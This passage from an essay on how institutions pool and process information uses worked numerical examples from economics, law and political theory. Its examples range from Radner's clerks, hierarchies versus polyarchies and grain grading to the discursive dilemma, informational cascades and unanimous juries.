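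Splitting the work can also be a mistake. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) models managers who receive new data while they are still adding up the old. A manager who spends the morning on a subordinate's summary of the last five days' news has no time for today's newspaper. When conditions change fast enough, the newspaper is more useful than the summary. In one case in the paper, each decision is best left to a single manager even though additional managers cost nothing.

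### Checking

Verification can use up resources even when nobody is lying. Radner describes a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald studied. An army wants to know whether a batch of 1,000 artillery shells is sound, but it can fully test a shell only by firing it. Wald's method was to decide after each shot whether to accept the batch, reject it or fire another shell, which often uses up fewer shells than testing a sample of fixed size.

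An audit can be worth much more than the errors it finds because contractors, unlike shells, behave differently when they may be checked. Suppose a contractor can bill the town $4,000 for a hole that nobody dug, and the auditor checks one invoice in ten at random. If she recovers the money whenever she catches a false bill, any fine above $36,000 makes false billing lose money on average, even if the town never digs up the other nine sites. The auditor needs the right to inspect the site, and the contractor has to believe that the town will collect the fine, but she doesn't have to be cleverer than he is.

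Honest people also make mistakes, and the effect of their mistakes depends on how the organisation arranges its evaluators. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two evaluators approve it in turn. In what they called a polyarchy, a second firm may take up a project that the first has turned down. They likened the two to relays connected in series and in parallel.

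Suppose a fifth of projects are good, and each good one gains 1 while each bad one loses 1. An ordinary evaluator approves good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3. Working alone, she earns 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.08 per project, which is worse than rejecting everything. If two such evaluators must both approve, the probabilities become 0.64 and 0.09, and the pair earns +0.056 per project. A better evaluator approves good projects with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.2.

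| Arrangement | Ordinary evaluators | Better evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One evaluator | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Two, and both must approve | +0.056 | +0.13 |
| Two, and either may approve | −0.216 | −0.09 |

Two ordinary evaluators in series do better than one good evaluator alone, and better than two good evaluators in parallel, who lose money. The best result requires both good evaluators and the right arrangement. The first column is a counterexample to the claim that members' ability determines a group's performance, because the same two people earn 0.056 or lose 0.216 depending on the rule about who must sign.

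Which arrangement is best depends on the share of good projects. If four fifths of the projects were good, two ordinary evaluators would earn 0.67 in parallel and 0.49 in series, because the main danger would then be rejecting a good one. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators err independently. If both rely on the same wrong map and always make the same mistakes, the second evaluator changes nothing and the result is −0.08 again, in series or in parallel.

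Sah and Stiglitz also considered evaluators who adapt their standards to the structure they work in. An evaluator in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck a project she accepts and that another firm may already have rejected it, so she becomes stricter. In one of their examples, this reverses the ranking, and the polyarchy earns more when good projects are in the minority. The table therefore holds only for evaluators with fixed standards, and a designer who ignored adaptation could choose the wrong structure.

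### What a faster mind would remove

The best reply for the reductionist, who thinks that enough intelligence could replace the institution, comes from the example of Radner's clerks, who divide the addition because each of them is slow. Van Zandt and Radner grant that, given enough time, a single person can do almost any computation that a group can. Someone a thousand times faster than the clerks would add up the 1,024 reports well before they did, so the office would be unnecessary. The iron law of delay also supports the reductionist, because once there are enough clerks, only faster ones reduce the delay further. Similarly, Sah and Stiglitz note that hierarchies and polyarchies would perform identically if evaluators never erred, in which case the town would not need the second signature.

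Better reasoning would also help because people do not know everything that follows from what they already know. Radner considers this problem at least as important as ignorance of the facts. His example is the telephone company AT&T, whose managers might know a great deal about their industry and about business organisations and still be unable to work out how to reorganise the firm. A sufficiently good reasoner might be able to tell them how.

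The reductionist is probably right, then, about much of the effort of processing information. Acquiring it is different, because thinking harder is no substitute for reading a gauge. A better reasoner would need fewer readings, just as the statistical model in Flint reduced the number of holes needed, but someone would still have to take some readings.

Private information is even harder to handle. Radner imagines that one division of a firm wants 50,000 custom parts from another. Only the buying division knows what the parts are worth to it, and only the selling division knows what they would cost to make. Management knows neither figure. Each division submits a sealed bid. The sale goes through only if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price, and the price is the midpoint of the two.

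Suppose the value and the cost could each be anything from zero to $1 million, with every amount equally likely. In the standard solution, each side shades its bid to get a better price. If the parts are worth $600,000 to the buyer and would cost the seller $500,000, the buyer offers about $483,000 and the seller asks about $583,000. The sale falls through, and the firm misses a $100,000 gain. In this solution the parts change hands only when they are worth at least $250,000 more than they cost, so the firm loses about 16 percent of the gains it could have made. Radner reports that no other mechanism does better for this problem. But the sealed-bid rule has infinitely many other solutions, some of them worthless, so management cannot be sure of getting this one.

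Greater intelligence in the two divisions would not rescue the sale, because the solution already assumes that both calculate perfectly. They lose the $100,000 because each has a reason to hide its figure. (Experimental subjects, who rarely bid as the theory predicts, do about as well on average.)

Making management cleverer would not be enough to get honest figures. If management knew how each division shades its bids, it could work out the true figures and order the sale, but divisions that expected this would bid differently. Management can get honest figures only by promising in advance how it will use them and keeping that promise, even when this means forgoing a sale that it can see would be profitable. The revelation principle, a general result in economics, implies that a central authority with unlimited processing power can do at least as well as any decentralised arrangement. But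 the result assumes that the authority can bind itself to rules about what it will do with each report, and such rules are an institution, even if only one mind administers them.

The reductionist could answer that a very capable management would not need to ask, because it could estimate the buyer's figure from past orders and the seller's from the electricity bill. This is a good answer to the extent that the divisions cannot conceal such information. Management also needs access to the orders and bills. A firm's owner can insist on that access, but a town cannot so easily demand the private accounts of every company that might bid for its pipes.

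Hayek thought it "just conceptually possible" that one mind with all the information could find the solution that prices bring about, but he denied that any mind would ever have all the information. He thought it would lack knowledge of people's ends as well as of where tin is, since the problem is to use resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". If people know their own ends and merely keep them private, this is the same difficulty that the two divisions had. A resident may well know what she would pay for clean water at her own tap, but she is less likely to have decided, before anyone has asked her, how long her street should wait so that another street can go first.

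## How institutions keep a shared judgement about purposes

A resident who has never considered how long her street should wait for new pipes has no answer for the council to collect. People who hold the third position think that much of what a group wants is like this. On this view, members arrive with interests and grievances, but the town has no aim of its own until they have argued and voted under some procedure. An institution therefore produces a judgement about purposes that members can look up, act on and later change, as well as finding out what people already want.

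Keeping a shared judgement about purposes in use takes a lot of work. Suppose a council has voted that the poorest district gets new pipes first. Someone has to decide what this means for a street that is half poor. Contractors need to know what will count as breaking the promise, and residents need a way to complain if the plan isn't working. All of this requires people to get and share information, and much of what institutions do about purposes is to make that easier.

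### A public answer to what counts as wrong

In *What is Law?* (2012), law professor Gillian Hadfield and political scientist Barry Weingast ask how a group could enforce rules without police or a court that can punish anyone. Their model has one seller and two buyers who deal with each other repeatedly.

Suppose a contractor does a pipe job every month for each of two landlords, one with a nursing home and one with student flats. Each landlord pays him $100 in advance. A proper job costs him $60, which he saves if he skimps. If he skimps on one job and one landlord refuses to hire him the next month, he loses $40 in profit, so he still comes out ahead. If both refuse, he loses $80, which is more than he saved.

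The landlords disagree about what counts as skimping. The owner of the nursing home thinks it is outrageous to leave the water off overnight. The owner of the flats hardly cares about that but wants her garden put back as it was. Neither can easily learn everything the other would object to. So when the nursing home complains, the owner of the flats cannot tell whether the complaint justifies a boycott, and the contractor cannot tell which shortcuts would lead to one.

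Hadfield and Weingast's solution is what they call a common logic, a public source that classifies conduct as wrongful or not. It could be a merchants' guild, the elders of a village or a supreme court. It has no power to punish, but it publishes enough of its reasoning for anyone to predict how it would rule on a new case. If the contractor does something to either landlord that the source classifies as wrongful, both landlords boycott him for a month.

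The owner of the flats can gain by giving up a month's work over a wrong to somebody else. Suppose a finished job is worth $150 to her, and an undeterred contractor would cheat her, by her own standards, one month in five. A month's dealing with him is then worth 0.8 × 150 − 100 = $20 on average, which is what a boycott costs her. If the threat of boycotts stopped all the cheating, she would gain 0.2 × 150 = $30 a month. If the public source's judgements match hers on only half of what she considers cheating, she gains $15 a month and recovers the cost of the boycott in two months. If they match on only a tenth, she needs seven months and may not bother.

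She must also expect the other landlord to join the boycott. In the model, she punishes because if she ever fails to boycott when the source calls for it, he and the contractor will conclude that she no longer finds the standard worth defending, and the deterrence will end.

Hadfield and Weingast derive several familiar features of law from these incentives. The standard has to be fairly stable, because a landlord who joins a boycott today does so for protection in later months. It has to be open to argument, because she needs some assurance that it will take account of her garden when she needs that protection. And one body has to settle what the standard means, because if the landlords interpret it differently, each may mistake an honest disagreement for a refusal to cooperate.

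The public source mainly saves people from having to learn each other's private standards. If 1,000 landlords each had to learn what the other 999 would object to, they would have 999,000 sets of objections to learn between them, instead of one set each from the public source.

In the model, the source's classifications are common knowledge, which requires more than everyone knowing them. In game theory, as Shalizi explains in *Liberty was Born from Endless Meetings*, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose every landlord in town privately knows that the contractor cheated the nursing home. Each may still not boycott the contractor, for fear of being the only one. If an official reads the ruling aloud at a meeting they all attend, each can see that the others heard it too.

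Shalizi doubts that any real group has common knowledge in this endless sense, and he thinks shared expectations would have most of the same effects. This seems right, but it only slightly weakens the argument, since the landlords would still need one place to look. Hadfield and Weingast expect the arrangement to survive some ambiguity, though they haven't proved it. They prove that such an order is possible, not that groups tend to create one, but they point to medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as real cases of law without central enforcement.

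One uncomfortable implication of their result is that the standard has to serve only the people whose help the boycott needs. If two rich buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the model allows a standard that ignores every wrong done to a peasant.

### Grades and what they leave out

A ruling on whether conduct is wrongful is about as simple as a public summary can be. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi treat grades, census categories and economic statistics as coarse-grainings too, like the price of tin in Hayek's example. They note that even macaques use them. Macaques exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough consensus about who could beat whom, so none of them has to remember every fight or start a new one to find out. Villagers can keep track of one another through gossip, but millions of strangers need less personal summaries.

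Farrell and Shalizi take an example from *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), the historian William Cronon's book about Chicago. Farmers in the region used to ship wheat in sacks, and each farmer's sacks stayed separate until a buyer had inspected them. Railways and grain elevators, tall warehouses with machines that lift grain into bins, made it much cheaper to pour everyone's wheat together. In the 1850s the Chicago Board of Trade, an association of merchants, therefore defined grades of wheat. A farmer who delivered 100 bushels of a grade got a receipt for 100 bushels of that grade, and a buyer in New York could purchase the receipt without seeing the grain.

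One inspector checked each load once, so each new buyer no longer had to check it. Honest buyers and sellers both gained from knowing what they were trading.

But the grades did not record differences within a grade, and the elevator owners learned to profit from this. Suppose wheat that is at least 90 percent clean counts as top grade and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sells for $0.80. One farmer brings 100 bushels that are 96 percent clean, and another brings 100 bushels that are 84 percent clean. The elevator owner pays them $180 altogether. He then mixes the two loads into 200 bushels that are 90 percent clean and sells them all as top grade for $200, making $20. The first farmer gets nothing extra for bringing wheat cleaner than the grade required.

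The farmers felt that someone was robbing them. According to Farrell and Shalizi, the farmers struggled to organise against this because the system looked technical and its unfairness was hard to explain. Finer grades would have left less room for mixing but required more inspection and made the market for each grade smaller, so some loss was unavoidable. Where to draw the lines between grades, and who could mix across them, were political choices. In 1871 Illinois put grain inspection under a state commission.

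Grades like these are partly judgements about purposes, because nobody can rank wheat without deciding what it is for. The same would be true if the town gave every street a priority score from 1 to 5, based on lead risk and income. The crews could plan a year's work from the scores without going back to the council. But a rich street's score would not show that a poor family lived there, and a councillor who wanted to help that family would have to argue against the score.

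### Who chooses the ends

Somebody has to decide what the score should reward. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon described a decision as a conclusion drawn from two kinds of premise. Observation can test a factual premise, such as the claim that houses built before 1930 usually have lead pipes, but not a value premise, such as the claim that children's health comes before low bills. An organisation can therefore let different people supply different premises. The clerk who draws up next month's schedule takes the values from the council and the facts from the engineers, so she doesn't have to settle either herself.

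In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano uses a similar division of labour to explain how ordinary citizens can govern a modern state. He argues that citizens should choose society's aims, including how much of one aim to give up for another, and leave it to politicians and experts to find the means. This saves voters' attention, because they can have a considered opinion about how much the town should pay to protect small children without reading about corrosion chemistry.

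The experts may pursue aims of their own, and voters cannot follow their reasoning well enough to notice. Christiano later answered that different people's understanding overlaps. A politician's adviser may not be able to do an economist's research but can often tell whether it supports the policy. Journalists and rival parties can understand the adviser, and voters can understand some of the journalists. Rival experts also have reason to expose one another.

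Citizens can also get better at deciding whom to listen to. Josiah Ober, in *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens*, argues that Athenians acquired this skill by taking part in politics. He cites Plato's remark that when the assembly discussed shipbuilding, it refused to listen to anyone who knew nothing about ships. Ober (2013), in *Democracy's Wisdom*, finds that Aristotle and Athenian lawmaking offer a middle way between adding up people's independent guesses and relying on deliberation.

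Ends and means are never divided this neatly, as Simon knew. Farrell and Shalizi recall his example of the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that gave jobs to the unemployed during the Depression. It was supposed both to stimulate the economy and to give immediate help to people out of work, and a project that was good for one aim could be poor for the other. Its officials had to choose between these aims as they went along. A crew that finds a lead pipe under an old tree that the whole street loves faces the same kind of choice. The council has never said how to weigh trees against safety, and the foreman has to decide within days.

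So officials make value judgements at every level, and a group that believes its experts only choose means will miss many of them. The division of labour still saves attention if the foreman can send an awkward case back to the council. Whether a wise enough person or a capable enough machine could settle the question for the council is a separate dispute.

### Settling a question and reopening it

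Precedent saves a group from debating the same question repeatedly. Once the council has decided about one tree, it can apply that decision to the next. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921) that judges could barely cope if lawyers were free to reopen every past decision in every case.

People outside the council chamber save effort too. A contractor who has read the ruling on the tree can plan the next street without asking anyone. Hadfield and Weingast therefore count a body of past decisions as a general standard, even without a written rule, as long as people can study the decisions and make a reasonable guess about a new case.

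Archives and standard procedures are a less formal kind of precedent. Ober thinks they make an organisation more expert and efficient, but that members who have learned the routine too well will keep following it after circumstances change, as with Arrow's crews and their old symbols. His remedy is to keep some members who have not fully absorbed the routine. Precedents about purposes can become outdated even if the facts about pipes stay the same, because the people who set them wanted something their grandchildren do not.

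A group therefore needs a way to revise its judgements. Customs change too, but slowly and without anyone deciding to change them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, on whom Hadfield and Weingast draw, identified law with having rules about rules, including rules for changing them. Such rules let a resident appeal against the decision on her own tree and let the council amend the general policy on trees.

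The American philosopher John Dewey thought of democracy as a kind of inquiry. On his account, a policy is like a hypothesis that the people living under it test. They judge it by whether they are satisfied, on reflection, with the practical results, and they don't need a correct answer fixed in advance.

Elizabeth Anderson developed this idea in "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006). She compared Dewey's account with Condorcet's theorem and with Hong and Page's model of diverse problem solvers, and argued that Dewey's better explains why democracies have discussion before a vote and protests and further elections after it. Condorcet's theorem covers only a single vote, but Anderson argued that much of the useful information arrives after the decision, from the people it has hurt.

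Anderson's case study was of village groups that manage forests in South Asia. Women there gather much of the firewood and fodder, so they know a lot about the state of the forest and what a household needs from it. Men dominated the groups. Groups that excluded women tended to make rules, such as complete bans on collecting firewood, that many women could not obey while still meeting their households' needs. An expert could have gathered the missing information with a survey, but it would have been cheaper to let the women speak at meetings and give them some power in the group.

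Complaints generally spare an institution the expense of gathering information. A resident whose tap still runs brown six months after the crew left will usually report it for free, as long as she thinks the person she tells has to listen.

Many political theorists dislike any defence of democracy that rests on what it helps people to know. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy*, lists followers of Hannah Arendt and John Rawls, who want to keep truth and politics apart, and egalitarians who care about the fairness of the procedure. The objection about truth applies less to an account like Dewey's than to one in which the majority tracks a correct answer. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* adds a related point, that persistent dissent may show that people have not properly understood the problem, whereas on the view that the majority has found the correct answer,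 anyone who still objects is simply wrong.

Dewey's test also has a weakness, because people get used to bad water and may be satisfied with it. The result also depends heavily on whose satisfaction counts. In the forest villages, the men may well have been satisfied even if the women were not.

Revising a judgement can also conflict with relying on it. Few people would join a boycott today to defend a standard that might be gone next month. Athens tried to allow for both revision and reliance. After a run of disasters in the late fifth century BC, its citizens put their laws in order and decided that the assembly's ordinary decrees could no longer override them. Changing a law now required a slower procedure. Too much rigidity is also dangerous. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that a national constitution lasts about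 nineteen years on average, and they found that constitutions with a workable amendment procedure tend to last longer.

### Paying for attention

All of this needs people who will sit through the meetings. The voter in the referendum on pipes could expect to gain about $4 by reading the engineers' report, and she has no more reason to think hard about what the town should aim at. One answer is to choose a few citizens and pay them to attend.

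Classical Athens did this on a large scale. It had about 30,000 citizens, all men, and every year it drew lots for a Council of 500, which prepared the assembly's agenda and ran much of the daily administration. Each of ten tribes supplied fifty members, and each tribe combined villages from the coast and the interior with districts of the city. A man could serve at most two years in his life. By the late fourth century he received five obols for each day he attended, less than a labourer's wage, but the pay made it easier for a poor man to serve.

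Ober uses Prasiai, a village on the east coast with perhaps 180 to 200 citizens, to explain what the Council added. Everyone there knew everyone else, so the villagers knew whose advice to trust about boats and whose to trust about barley. But in such a village people's friends are all friends with each other, and little news comes in or gets out. Prasiai sent three men to the Council each year, which made ninety places over thirty years. A large share of the village's men would therefore have spent a year working beside strangers from the rest of Attica and then come home.

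Ober thinks an arrangement like this has to solve three problems. People who know something useful need a reason to share it, which in Athens was often public honour. Sharing it must cost them little, which is why the city compensated them. And the group must be able to ignore what is false or irrelevant, which it did by relying on experienced members. Recruiting the 500 cleverest Athenians would not have solved any of these problems.

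Ober credits the Council and similar institutions with much of Athens' success over more than a thousand rival cities. Shalizi finds the description persuasive but not the causal claim. Athens also had silver mines and a good position for trade, so its democracy may have been a luxury that "the Dubai of Hellas" could afford. He suggests comparing it with other cities that had similar advantages, which Ober's book doesn't do. He also thinks that Ober makes the citizens' interests too harmonious. They quarrelled over how to divide the gains from cooperation, and one merit of democracy was that they could bargain about it without killing each other. (The women, slaves and resident foreigners had no part in the bargain.)

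In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia tried something similar on the single question of how to elect its legislature. Officials chose a man and a woman by lot from each of 79 electoral districts and added two Indigenous members, for a total of 160 besides the chair. They paid members C$150 for each day of meetings. Members spent the winter learning about electoral systems, held public hearings around the province in the spring, and deliberated in the autumn. The exercise cost about C$5.5 million, or less than C$2 per resident.

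The assembly's members first agreed on the purposes that mattered most to them, which were proportional results, local representatives and more choice for voters. They then looked for a system that would serve all three, and voted 146 to 7 for a form of the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several members.

No one had elected the assembly, so its recommendation lacked legitimacy, which gives even people who disagree with a decision a reason to accept it. The government therefore put the recommendation to a referendum in 2005, in which 57.7 percent voted in favour, short of the required 60 percent. In a second referendum in 2009, support dropped to 39 percent.

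The province had got 160 people to deliberate carefully and well, but it had much less success in passing on what they had learned. Researchers who surveyed voters in 2005 found more support for its proposal among those who knew about the assembly, but by 2009 voters had largely forgotten the assembly. Most British Columbians had never met a member, whereas a citizen of Prasiai could ask a neighbour what the Council had been thinking.

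### How the machinery fails

A group that uses a measure of its purpose can lose sight of the purpose itself. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people with rich values that are hard to state, who enter a setting that offers a simpler version of those values, usually a number, and gradually adopt that version in place of their own. For example, somebody buys a fitness tracker to get healthier and ends up caring about the step count. Nguyen also discusses American law schools. Before a magazine began to rank them, a school could devote itself to training lawyers for the poor, and applicants had to ask themselves what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the ranking existed, schools and applicants could all use its standard instead of working out their own.

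Value capture differs from cheating because its victims sincerely pursue the number, whereas a cheat knows the real purpose and fakes the number. Suppose the town starts to judge its crews by the share of holes in which they find lead. The crews could reach 100 percent by digging only where records already prove there is lead, and nobody would learn what is under the other streets. The council would have trouble noticing, because it judges progress by that same percentage. Simple measures are still useful, since a town cannot base a budget on rich and subtle values. But somebody needs a reason to keep comparing the measure with the purpose, as a councillor does when constituents are angry.

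Insiders can also take over a standard deliberately. Suppose a new rule about pipe fittings would add $20 to the bills of 10,000 households and bring a single supplier $200,000. The supplier will send a lawyer to every meeting of the standards committee, but no household will. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain and shape the regulations that govern them, partly because voters have little reason to learn about them. More intelligent members would not obviously help, since the supplier's lawyer may be the most intelligent person in the room. A rival often helps more. In Farrell and Shalizi's example, the US Navy also flies planes, so it knows enough to recognise an expensive Air Force vanity project and has a motive to tell its friends in Congress.

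Maoist China had no such rivals during the Great Leap Forward. The leadership wanted enormous harvests. Local officials who reported them won praise, while those who reported ordinary ones risked punishment. Provincial officials therefore exaggerated their statistics year after year. For 1958 the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain, almost double its later figure of about 200 million.

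The state based its share on the reported harvest. Suppose a county harvests 100 tonnes and the state takes 30 percent. An honest report leaves the county with 70 tonnes. If its officials report 200 tonnes, the state takes 60, and the county has to live on 40. Harvests were also falling, partly because the government had moved farmers into other work such as making steel. More than 30 million people starved, according to the estimate that Farrell and Shalizi cite.

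The statistic had been useful because it let Beijing plan without visiting every field, but without those visits Beijing could not see that it was false. People who knew better had no safe way to say so. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and started a campaign against others who shared his doubts. Amartya Sen has argued that a free press and an opposition would have made it very hard for the government to continue the policy. The problem has continued after Mao in a milder form. Farrell and Shalizi describe how later Chinese leaders promoted provincial officials for economic growth and got doctored growth figures, while local officials used force to discourage citizens from taking complaints to the capital.

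The rules were only partly to blame. *Wise Collectives* discusses the philosopher Christian List's suggestion that a group is wise in a "thin" sense if its procedures give reliable and consistent judgements, but argues that a fuller kind of wisdom, which includes understanding what is worth pursuing, also depends on the members' intellectual virtues. A county official in 1959 could see the fields as well as anyone, and most of those who inflated the figures were probably not stupid. To report the true harvest, an official needed honesty, a good deal of courage, and a superior who wanted to know it.

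## Whether able members guarantee an able group

Able members do not guarantee an able group, because a group's judgement can also depend on the rule it uses to reach a decision. Economists and philosophers have studied this with theoretical models of groups whose members are honest, want the right answer and never reason badly. In several ordinary settings, these groups judge better under some rules than under others. It is therefore not safe to assume that the officials who reported the false harvest figures of 1958 were solely to blame, or that cleverer and braver officials would have done better.

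### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. By law, a defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it. Three judges hold these opinions:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
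| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's opinions are consistent, but if the court votes on all three questions, it will contradict itself by finding that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he is not liable. It can avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability, and find him not liable, or by voting only on the two grounds, and find him liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

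Voting point by point can even lead a group to a decision that every member opposes. In another of their examples, three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each point, so a point-by-point vote would approve it.

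A court can vote on each ground separately or directly on liability, and neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each judge is right about each ground 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the defendant is liable, voting on the grounds gives the right verdict about 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for voting on liability. If there was a valid contract but no breach, the same judges do better by voting on liability, reaching the right verdict about 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for voting on the grounds.

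A group can also get into this trouble when it votes on connected questions months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that resolves in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may oppose that, some of them people who opposed the tax cut and others people who opposed the defence spending. The more a group relies on precedent, the more often its earlier votes will partly settle the question it faces.

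### Why no other voting rule removes the problem

The judges might hope to find a better rule than simple majority. List and Pettit proved that they cannot, if the rule must always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements that includes whatever follows from them, and must also meet three conditions:

- It works for every combination of opinions that logically consistent members could hold (universal domain).
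- It gives the same result if any two members swap opinions, so nobody's vote has special weight (anonymity).
- It treats all propositions alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same answer (systematicity).

The proof for three judges uses the table, where two judges think the contract was valid, two think there was a breach, and two think that these are not both true. Each claim has two supporters, so a rule that ignores who the supporters are and treats propositions alike must give the same answer to all three. If it accepts them all, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, the court contradicts itself again, because rejecting "not both" means accepting that the contract was valid and that there was a breach, which it has also rejected.

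The theorem resembles an older one by Kenneth Arrow about combining people's rankings of options. Both show that conditions that look harmless individually cannot all hold at once. But systematicity is a strong condition, as List and Pettit admit, and real groups often give it up. For example, a court that votes on the grounds and deduces the verdict from them treats the grounds differently from the conclusion.

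Groups can also avoid contradiction by giving up something else. A presiding judge could decide whenever the majorities conflict, but her opinion would then have special weight. If the court required more than two thirds for any finding, it would never contradict itself on these three questions, but in the table it could make no findings. Discussion might also bring the judges' opinions closer together. If the judges can line up so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side, majority voting will not produce a contradiction, because the majority will agree with the middle judge on every proposition.

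Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that one cannot naturally read these conditions as descriptions of how groups behave. This limits how often one should expect the dilemma in practice. A group also may not need to be consistent. *Wise Collectives* suggests that a wise agent might need consistency only about matters that bear on living well. A court needs it more than most groups because it owes the losing side an explanation, and finding that a defendant breached a valid contract does not explain a ruling that the defendant owes nothing.

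List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgement on a proposition must generally depend on its members' whole sets of judgements, not only on what they think about that proposition. Suppose a second court, like the one in the dilemma, has one judge who finds the defendant liable and two who do not, but in this court both of those two deny that there was a valid contract. If both courts vote on the grounds, the first finds the defendant liable and the second does not, though the judges' opinions on liability are the same in each.

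List and Pettit add that this leaves nothing mysterious about group agency. In their later book *Group Agency*, they drew the stronger conclusion that one cannot readily reduce facts about groups to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this inference is invalid. The objection seems right about the example, since a clerk who knew all the judges' opinions and the court's voting rule could predict every verdict. But she would need to know the rule, which she could not infer from the judges' abilities.

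### Copying the neighbours

Groups often settle on something without a vote, as members choose one after another and watch what the others do. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee described how this can go wrong. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently described the same problem.

Suppose the households on a street choose in turn between two water filters, A and B. Only one removes lead, and at the start each is equally likely to be the right one. Every household has a home test that identifies the right filter with probability 0.7. Households can see which filter their neighbours installed but not their neighbours' test results.

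Ann chooses first and follows her test, so Bob can tell from her filter what her test showed. If his own test agrees, he buys the same filter, and if it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Ann and Bob both install A, but Carol's test favours B. Ann's test certainly favoured A, and Bob's probably did. On this evidence, the probability that A is the right filter is about 57 percent, so Carol sensibly installs A.

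She would also have installed A if her test had favoured it, so Dan learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. So is everyone after him. The whole street therefore installs A on the evidence of at most two tests, however many households there are. This is an informational cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own information because of what earlier people did.

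With tests of this accuracy, Ann and Bob start a cascade on the right filter with probability 0.595 and on the wrong one with probability 0.195. Otherwise their choices differ and cancel out, leaving Carol in the same position Ann was in. A cascade eventually begins, and the probability that it is wrong is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent. If the tests were right 80 percent of the time, that probability would still be about 14 percent.

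A street of a thousand careful households ends up with the right filter about 75 percent of the time, hardly better than one household that relies on its own test. The majority of Condorcet's 101 independent voters, each right 60 percent of the time, was right in about 98 percent of cases. To do as well by copying, the households would need home tests that were right about 96 percent of the time.

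Bikhchandani and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which people see their predecessors' information as well as their actions. In the second arrangement, each new test adds to what everyone knows, and enough contrary results will correct an early mistake. Residents of the street could get this benefit by pinning their test results to a noticeboard, without anyone becoming a better judge of filters.

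Cascades are also easy to break. If the newspaper publishes one more test in favour of B, as accurate as the others, after Ann and Bob have both installed A, the next household will go back to following its own test. A single conclusive result would have an even greater effect. The general proof assumes that nobody ever gets one, but on a real street somebody may, such as a resident who works in a laboratory.

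The pattern seems to occur outside the models too. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that patients refuse good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them. It also cites field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices rather than their own information.

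If Carol installed B anyway, her chance of having the right filter would fall from 57 percent to 43. But if her neighbours knew that she had followed her test, they would all learn something from it. Judged by her own interests, she would be making a mistake, though one that helps the street. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) urge scepticism about real-life stories in which irrational members make up a rational group, and argue that cascades are better understood as a matter of cooperation in gathering knowledge. On that view, Carol may be knowingly accepting a lower chance of having the right filter to give other people useful information.

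### A jury that has to agree

Jurors who vote at the same time cannot copy one another, but a clever juror can still consider what the others' votes would mean. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that this reasoning can undermine the rule requiring a unanimous vote to convict, which people usually defend as a protection for the innocent.

To illustrate their reasoning, suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and each of twelve jurors forms a private impression of the case that is right 70 percent of the time. The jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. They vote once, without discussion, and the defendant goes free unless all twelve vote to convict.

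A juror whose impression is that the defendant is innocent can affect the verdict only if the other eleven all vote to convict. If they are following their own impressions, then eleven jurors have an impression of guilt and the defendant is almost certainly guilty, so she should vote to convict too. The other jurors can reason the same way. But if they all voted to convict regardless of their impressions, their votes would contain no information, and she should follow her own impression. In equilibrium, a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent votes to convict about 82 percent of the time.

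| Arrangement | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One juror alone | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Twelve jurors, seven votes convict | 4% | 12% | 92% |
| Twelve must agree, and vote on their impressions | almost none | 99% | 51% |
| Twelve must agree, and vote strategically | 21% | 48% | 66% |

Under a simple majority, the jurors have no reason to vote against their own impressions, and the jury does well. Under unanimity, the jurors' cleverness partly makes up for a bad rule, since voting strategically raises the share of correct verdicts from 51 percent to 66. But they then convict a fifth of innocent defendants, and the twelve still do worse together than any one of them would alone. The risk of convicting the innocent grows with the size of the jury. Three jurors under the same rule would convict about 14 percent of innocent defendants.

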